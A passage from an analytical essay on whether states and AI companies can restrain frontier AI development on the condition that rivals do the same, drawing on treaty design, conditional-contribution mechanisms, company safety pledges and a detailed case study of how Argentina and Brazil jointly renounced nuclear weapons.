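The failure affected testing less than one might expect. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. Many states evidently found it worthwhile not to test even without a treaty in force, although they could not use the on-site inspections it would have provided. Restraint in AI would probably be harder to sustain this way, because the nuclear powers had already learned a good deal from past tests, while a state that stops developing AI gives up systems it has never had.

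If fewer ratifications are required, a treaty can take effect without the states that matter most. Forty countries without frontier AI could bring an AI treaty into force while the United States and China kept developing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided both problems by requiring ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, and France and China joined in 1992. If the clause had named them too, the treaty would not have taken effect until then. Another approach is to let each state waive the conditions for entry into force for itself, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco did for Latin America's nuclear-free zone.

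A smaller initial coalition can also break a chain. In the four-state example, A and B could stop without C and D if B were willing to rely on A's restraint instead of C's. Whether B should depends on how dangerous C and D are. Snidal found that extra states make unequal trade deals easier to accept, but in a renunciation each extra contender is another state that can refuse. The first coalition therefore needs to include every existing contender, though countries far from the frontier can join later.

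### Offers with a number attached

Economists have designed a mechanism that combines conditional offers to contribute to a public good, without anyone having to name a particular partner. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each participant can offer to contribute if at least k participants do so in total.

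A small change in one state's offer can save part of an agreement. Suppose that A will stop if all four states stop, B if at least three do and C if at least two do, while D refuses. Under the removal procedure, A drops out because D has refused, B drops out because only two states remain, and C drops out because it is alone. But if B lowers its requirement from three to two, B and C can both stop.

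Reischmann and Oechssler call an offer unexploitable if it carries no risk for the participant that makes it. In the earlier example of several contenders, each of five states gained 0.7 if all five stopped but lost 0.48 if it was one of only four that stopped, so a safe offer would have to require all five to stop. With ten contenders, a state gained 0.16 if it was one of nine that stopped, so its offer could safely require only nine.

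They prove that if participants make only safe offers and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient. No other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. But an efficient outcome doesn't require everyone to contribute. If each of the ten contenders offers to stop provided that nine stop in total, one can withdraw its offer and the other nine will still stop. By the earlier figures, the one that withdraws would end up 4.15 better off than if it had joined them.

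The other nine could prevent this by agreeing to stop only if all ten do. If the last state then stayed out, the race would restart and it would lose the 0.7 it gains from a joint stop. This strict condition gives it a reason to join, but also lets it make the agreement collapse by refusing.

For a slowdown, states could make graded offers. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), each participant can offer to contribute x units if total contributions reach y. A government might similarly offer a one-third cut in the computing power its companies use for training if all the contenders' cuts together reached a certain amount.

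Such mechanisms suit governments worried about safety better than those worried about their position relative to rivals. An accident in any laboratory might harm everyone, so the number of states that stop gives some indication of the danger. But a government that mainly fears one rival would have to name that rival in its offer. Governments would also still need monitoring, because they could promise to stop and secretly continue, whereas participants in the economists' mechanism cannot promise a contribution and then secretly keep it.

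### Companies that wait for competitors

AI companies face a similar problem. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

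The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix describes two situations in which it would delay its most capable models:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
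- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor near the frontier would release Anthropic from both commitments. If every company adopted the same appendix, they might all be careful or all be careless, and either outcome would be consistent with their promises. The commitments also depend on knowing what competitors are doing, which Anthropic concedes it often won't know.

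An unconditional first step can prompt such a group to act. On 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on pacing, Anthropic committed to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, whatever other companies did. OpenAI's Altman answered that day that "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

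The pledge proved harder to carry out. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. If Anthropic's next step depended on OpenAI doing "the same", the two companies could now disagree about whether OpenAI had done it.

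Accepting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* reports that Altman has said companies do not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before improving safety, but also that pacing does not mean stopping.

Conditional promises between companies carry a legal risk that promises between states do not. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Within about a week of his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says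 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid saying "we will slow down if you do", even when they mean it.

A law binding all the companies would make such promises unnecessary. Amodei wrote on 30 November that only a law could ensure universal compliance, but eleven weeks after his first essay Congress had passed none, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September have at least agreed on common dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The shared dates let them start together, but the commitments cover how they monitor their models and do not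 limit how fast they develop them.

### Governments that point to each other

An American law would still leave Chinese companies free to continue. In a September column in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution describes the same problem among companies and among countries, with each avoiding restraint because of the others. American laboratories may wait for the US government to bind their competitors while the government waits for China, so a Chinese refusal can keep American laboratories working at full speed.

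The South Asian case raises the question of whether the American and Chinese governments' conditions are sincere. Neither government has publicly said exactly what the other would have to do for it to stop. Until one does, "China will not stop" and "the Americans want to stay ahead" could be either real obstacles or excuses. A precise offer would help show which they are, because the other government could accept it.

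The most detailed attempt to shorten the chain is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want a halt that could last for decades, so every country would eventually have to take part.

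The proposed agreement nevertheless centers on two states, the United States and China. They would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and either could veto the proposals of a technical body beneath it. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below the amount used to train some leading models of 2025. Within 120 days, parties would have to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

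Other countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would face chip export controls and possibly sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, parties could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them. The two leaders would therefore try to secure other countries' restraint with rewards and threats instead of waiting for all of them to agree. If each leader is 80% reliable, the core of the agreement has a 64% chance of holding, compared with 41% for a chain of four equally reliable states.

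Controls on chips could make this plan workable against countries with little computing power of their own. Threats of force are less convincing against Russia, Britain or France, which have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every state into the agreement, but accept that militarily and economically powerful countries will join only if it serves their interests. Some of those countries may demand a seat on the council, and each new member with a veto would be another state on which restraint depends.

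The draft also tries to prevent one departure from setting off others. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips before it goes. The coalition could perhaps impose this on a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply, and if one of them left, the other would have little reason to stay. Scher and colleagues suggest the two could install switches in each other's data centres to shut down the chips permanently. That would make leaving less attractive but, like the similar arrangement in Plan A, it could tempt one side to strike first in a crisis.

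## How Argentina and Brazil gave up the nuclear option together

India cited China as the reason for its nuclear program, and China cited the superpowers, but Argentina and Brazil had only each other to satisfy. In 1991 they signed a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons and set up a joint agency to inspect their nuclear plants. Neither had built a bomb, so they were giving up the nuclear option, meaning the freedom to build one later without inspectors watching.

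Both countries seem to have lost very little by making the agreement. That would support the thesis if they lost little because both sides stopped. But they would also have lost little if neither country wanted a bomb, whatever the other did.

### Two programmes outside inspection

Argentina began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, and Brazil tried hard to catch up. In *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, the Argentine diplomat Carasales (1995) attributes the rivalry less to security fears than to the need to keep up with a competitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear plants, reserved a seat on its board for the most advanced country in each region. Argentina and Brazil took turns in their region's seat because the agency could not decide which of them was more advanced.

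In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil both learned to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the form of uranium that splits most easily. The same kind of plant can produce lightly enriched uranium, which fuels power stations, or highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Argentina enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and Brazil at the navy's Aramar centre in Iperó, São Paulo state. Argentina was also building a plant to extract plutonium, another bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

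Both governments kept these plants outside international safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. They refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let a few powers keep nuclear weapons while everyone else had to accept inspections. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, was not in force for either country. Argentina had signed but not ratified it, and Brazil had ratified it without waiving the conditions that had to be met before it took effect there.

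Brazil's armed forces also ran a secret "parallel programme". The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, the historian Spektor (2015) attributes this to rivalry over tight budgets rather than a grand plan. The evidence he collected suggests that the programme sought only low-level enrichment. It also had a site in the Cachimbo hills, in the Amazon, with shafts that looked suitable for a nuclear test.

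### From the river to the enrichment plants

In 1973 Brazil began building the Itaipu Dam on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina and a few miles from its border. Argentine officials saw advantages in a nuclear agreement with Brazil but wanted to settle their dispute over the river first, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled it in October 1979.

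Nuclear talks then moved quickly. In March 1980 the head of Nuclebrás, Brazil's state nuclear company, toured Argentina's main plants, including the unfinished plutonium plant. In his secret account, which the Wilson Center has published as *Report Sent by the President of Nuclebrás to Minister Saraiva Guerreiro* (1980), he described the talks as frank and cordial. On 17 May the military presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy, but it did not provide for mutual inspections.

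Civilians took power in Argentina in December 1983, under Raúl Alfonsín, and in Brazil in March 1985, under José Sarney. The Argentine foreign ministry made the next push in May 1985, proposing that the two countries apply safeguards to each other's plants and that both renounce "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers had once hoped to use for work such as digging canals.

According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, Brazil had not yet answered when its media reported, around the start of September 1985, that the army minister favoured developing a bomb. Argentina's ambassador asked for a meeting with the foreign minister. On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu the following month, Brazil would agree only to a joint working group. Their declaration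 of 30 November committed both countries to exclusively peaceful nuclear development, but neither could check whether the other was complying.

In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo revealed the shafts at Cachimbo. Alfonsín still invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. That September, before announcing publicly that Brazil could enrich uranium, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín. Argentina had given Brazil the same advance notice in 1983. The two presidents opened the enrichment plant at Aramar together on 8 April 1988, according to the texts in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988).

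A president walking through a plant cannot tell how far it enriches uranium or what happens to the product. The visits still gave each side some information, because they brought technical staff into buildings that had been closed to outsiders. They also showed that the presidents could reveal military secrets to a rival despite their own officers' objections.

The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* suggests that such meetings helped build personal trust between the leaders. That trust may explain the pace of cooperation between 1985 and 1988, but it cannot explain why the leaders' successors went further, since both men had left office by March 1990.

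### Inspectors at last

In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, sealed one of the shafts at Cachimbo and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations. On 28 November he and Carlos Menem of Argentina announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. They also agreed to negotiate with the IAEA and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for both countries.

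Four agreements followed:

- On 18 July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty limiting all their nuclear material and facilities to peaceful purposes. It bans both countries from testing, making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check.
- On 13 December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which lets the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear material in both countries. It took effect on 4 March 1994, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, and the IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.
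- Argentina ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco on 18 January 1994 and Brazil brought it fully into force on 30 May. They had first obtained amendments to its inspection rules, which they considered too intrusive and a threat to commercial secrets.
- Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 February 1995, and Brazil joined in 1998.

ABACC opened in July 1992, more than six and a half years after the Foz do Iguaçu declaration. Redick (2017), in a summary on the agency's website, writes that by the end of 1992 ABACC had reportedly received lists of all the nuclear material in both countries and design information for every plant. Checking this information took longer, and by mid-September 1993 the agency's inspectors had reportedly visited slightly fewer than half of about 60 facilities.

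According to Carasales, the two countries chose a joint agency because neither would have accepted inspectors who answered only to the other. Both could tolerate an agency with its own staff from both countries. According to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*, the agency is still the only two-country nuclear inspectorate in the world.

### Did each hold back because the other did?

In theory, the case fits the thesis well. A country gains little from a bomb if its rival has one too, and it gets no useful spillovers from the rival's bomb. By the formula for the two costs, both countries should therefore lose almost nothing by giving it up together. Argentina and Brazil were at a roughly similar level, so stopping left neither far behind, although a Brazilian foreign ministry brief of November 1985 accepted that Argentina was more advanced. No other Latin American country came close to either.

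But by the same formula, a state also loses little by stopping alone if neither state fears the other's bomb. How each government responded when the other seemed to be pulling ahead or cheating can help show whether the other side's restraint mattered.

According to Spektor, Argentina's 1983 announcement that it could enrich uranium did not worry Brazil's leaders enough to prompt a special effort of their own. He also found no compelling evidence that Brazil limited its programme to keep Argentina from responding in kind.

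Argentina had a better excuse to abandon restraint in 1986. It knew about the site at Cachimbo, and the Brazilian government kept denying the site's purpose until 1990. Argentine officials chose to continue the talks anyway. They told interviewers they had practised "strategic patience" because Brazil's nuclear decisions involved more people and took longer than Argentina's.

The third piece of evidence is a 2009 report by American diplomats in Buenos Aires. Argentine officials had told them that if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapon, Argentina would respond with an advanced but peaceful nuclear project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, and would not build a bomb. The officials had good reason to tell Americans this whatever they intended, but their statement is hard to reconcile with a policy of restraint that would last only as long as Brazil's.

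The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), written by the organisers of a conference of former officials that year, similarly describes the relationship between Argentina and Brazil as "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry in the first place".

That verdict may be a little too simple. Carasales, who knew many of the negotiators, thought assurance about the other side's intentions was tremendously important to both countries' security. Brazil would not have sent a plane over Pilcaniyeu if it had no interest in Argentina's nuclear plans. Documents on Brazil's programme are also scarce, and Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, warn that the former officials tended to describe the cooperation as smoother than the records show.

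Each side may also have stayed calm because it expected to have time to react. A country that has just learned to enrich uranium may still be years from a weapon, so its neighbour can wait and see. We can't infer from Argentina's patience over the shaft Brazil had dug how it would have reacted to a Brazilian nuclear test.

Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war against Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982. By 1984 its military academies no longer taught that Brazil was the most likely enemy. The claim that Argentina and Brazil had little use for a bomb except against each other is therefore only partly right. Brazil's promise gave Argentina no protection from Chile or Britain, so Argentina got nothing in return for giving up the option of a bomb against them. Yet it was Argentina that pressed for inspections, and it did so after its defeat. This suggests that its leaders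 put a low value on having a bomb at all.

Matching each other does seem to have mattered for money and prestige. Carasales reports that officials often justified new nuclear spending by the need to keep up with the neighbour. That argument lost its force once the contest ended. Spektor adds that Alfonsín and Sarney were neither able nor willing to shut down their programmes outright, which had powerful supporters. Cooperation let each country slow down without appearing to surrender to the other, much as a rule requiring helmets lets hockey players wear them without giving anyone an edge.

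### Could they have afforded a bomb, and did they want one?

The simplest rival explanation is that neither country was close to a bomb or seriously trying to build one. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that documents at the 2012 conference showed that neither was anywhere near a full weapons programme, and that foreign intelligence agencies had overestimated both. Carasales says flatly that neither ever started one. In a later article, *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (1999), he complains that most foreign governments had suspected Argentina for more than three decades.

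This seems right for Argentina, since historians have found no senior figure who pursued a bomb. Brazil is less clear. Some of its officers wanted an eventual weapons programme, and the shafts at Cachimbo are difficult to explain as part of a programme for reactor fuel. But these officers never dominated, and control of the nuclear programme went to the navy, which argued for nuclear-powered submarines and against weapons. Brazil therefore gave up an option that some people valued but that the government was not about to use.

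Both countries were short of money. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, Alfonsín's party thought nuclear power risky and unnecessary for Argentina, and cut its funding sharply. A government that cuts a programme because it cannot pay for it would do so whatever its neighbour did, so the shortage made restraint more attractive even for a country acting alone.

In a more specific version of this argument, Spektor draws on the political scientist Etel Solingen, who argued in 1994 that governments trying to open their economies have reason to accept nuclear restraint. Finance ministries and some companies in Argentina and Brazil believed that the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investment. Menem and Collor, the presidents who accepted inspectors, were more committed to financial liberalisation than their predecessors. The argument fits the agreements of 1990 and 1991 well, but not the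 visits of 1987 and 1988, which took place before either man was president.

### Generals, civilians and suppliers

Civilian rule is another common explanation. In a Stimson Center paper, Redick attributed the new policy to domestic political change and better relations between the two countries. Alfonsín hoped international commitments would help him control his officers, and civilian presidents took every step from the first declaration to the inspections.

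But generals had settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* also shows that Brazil's military government discussed sensitive nuclear matters with Argentina between 1983 and 1985. Civilian rule sped up a process already under way. An authoritarian government can evidently begin such a process, which matters for any agreement that includes China.

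Foreign suppliers put pressure on both countries. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil. The following year an American law blocked nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their plants to inspectors. At first this pressure had the unintended effect of leading Argentina and Brazil to develop the technology themselves, partly in secret, and to move closer together.

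The armed forces and the diplomats saw cooperation as protection from outside pressure. If the two countries reassured each other, they could tell the rest of the world that it had no reason to demand more. In August 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, had travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília to propose something similar, that the two countries inspect each other outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but the Argentines took it up.

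By 1990, vouching for each other no longer protected Argentina and Brazil from foreign pressure. Other governments still distrusted them, and the two countries accepted IAEA safeguards as well. Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, denies that this pressure was decisive. He concedes, though, that President Menem wanted a close alliance with the United States and found some difficult steps easier because Washington would welcome them. Carasales had an obvious motive to play down American influence. But both countries had withstood the same pressure for over a decade, so it probably worked only because money had run short and the new presidents wanted foreign investment.

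The evidence suggests that Argentina and Brazil sacrificed little by renouncing the bomb, mainly because neither government valued it much. Each government's restraint made the other's decision easier to defend at home. Money and outside pressure help explain why the two countries went beyond promises and let inspectors in.

### What they kept

Neither country gave up nuclear technology. In their declaration of April 1988, they insisted on an "inalienable right" to develop peaceful programmes without restrictions, and both kept their reactors and the right to enrich uranium. In 2004 Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil let inspectors in but would not show them the centrifuges, citing the risk of industrial espionage. Both countries have refused the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access.

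Brazil also kept its naval reactor programme, which dates from 1979. The submarine it is meant to power would carry ordinary torpedoes, but inspectors cannot check its nuclear fuel while it is at sea. Brazil and the IAEA therefore need a special arrangement to show that none of the fuel goes into a weapon. In 2024 the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, called for strict inspections.

The two sides had still not agreed on terms in March 2026, when Correio Braziliense interviewed the Brazilian navy's nuclear chief for *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Brazil feared that inspections would reveal sensitive details of the submarine.

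Delays to the submarine have made the dispute less urgent. In March, technicians were still assembling a land-based prototype of its reactor at Iperó. Brazil had spent about 40 billion reais since 2008 on the nuclear submarine and four conventional ones. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that by September the completion date had slipped to 2038 and the navy wanted another $194 million a year.

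President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended the submarine project at Aramar in August 2026. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported him as saying that the submarine would help Brazil stand alongside the members of the UN Security Council. Brazil is now measuring itself against the great powers, so Argentina could not make it easier for Brazil to give up the submarine by promising not to build one.

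Brazil's nuclear revival in the 2000s worried Argentina, which responded by seeking more joint projects. Spektor concludes that the inspections have managed the two countries' suspicions without ending them. An agreement that leaves both sides with enrichment plants has to keep working, because either side could use its plants to revive the nuclear option.

### How far the likeness to frontier AI goes

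The table compares the South American case with a possible agreement between the United States and China. The entries for AI are judgements.

| Feature | Argentina and Brazil | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Contenders | Two in the region | Two at present, perhaps more in a long stop |
| Starting positions | Roughly level | China some months behind |
| Fear of attack | Low, with no war between them since 1828 | High, with a dispute over Taiwan |
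| What each had already built | No bomb | Powerful systems in wide use |
| Civilian benefits given up | Almost none | Possibly very large |
| What inspectors would check | Nuclear material at about 60 facilities | Chips, and what they are computing |
| Stronger states able to apply pressure | Yes | None, though each can hurt the other |

The comparison with AI fails most seriously on civilian benefits. Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons but kept the other uses of nuclear technology, including electricity, medicine and research. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on certain AI weapons, enforced by inspectors, that let both countries keep building better models. Mutual renunciation of frontier AI would be more like closing the enrichment plants and building no new reactors, which neither government was willing to consider.

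Peaceful nuclear explosions are the exception. Both countries had long wanted to keep the right to conduct them, but the Guadalajara treaty bans them because nobody can technically distinguish a peaceful nuclear device from a bomb. The two governments gave up a civilian use to be sure of excluding a military one. Frontier AI presents the same difficulty, but renouncing it would mean giving up much more, because peaceful explosions had brought neither country any benefit.

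Argentina and Brazil also feared each other less than the United States and China do. Carasales doubted that countries could build nuclear trust while the rest of their relationship pointed to conflict, and he stressed that Argentina and Brazil had been competitors but never enemies in modern times. They settled their dispute over the river first, then made nuclear cooperation part of a much wider programme of trade and political agreements. The United States and China, by contrast, have been adding restrictions on each other's technology while they talk about AI.

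Argentina and Brazil also had more time because they had little fear of each other. They went more than six years without inspections after their first declaration, and Argentina could put up with Brazil's delays. AI rivals may have much less time, as Gan's simulation suggested, so the United States and China would probably need inspectors from the first day, before visits and exchanges had built any trust.

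ABACC itself may be easier to copy. Each government might accept a joint American and Chinese inspectorate more readily than inspectors who answered only to the other, and Brazil's screened centrifuges show that inspectors can do useful work without seeing everything. But counting uranium is easier than finding out what a data centre is computing, so hiding details there could keep inspectors from learning what they need to know.

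Such an agency would not reassure other countries. Carasales pointed out that two countries inspecting each other could be careless or collude against a third, and outsiders would have no way to know. Argentina and Brazil could turn to the IAEA, which had been inspecting nuclear plants for decades. The United States and China would have to create an equivalent for AI before they could ask other countries to trust their agreement.
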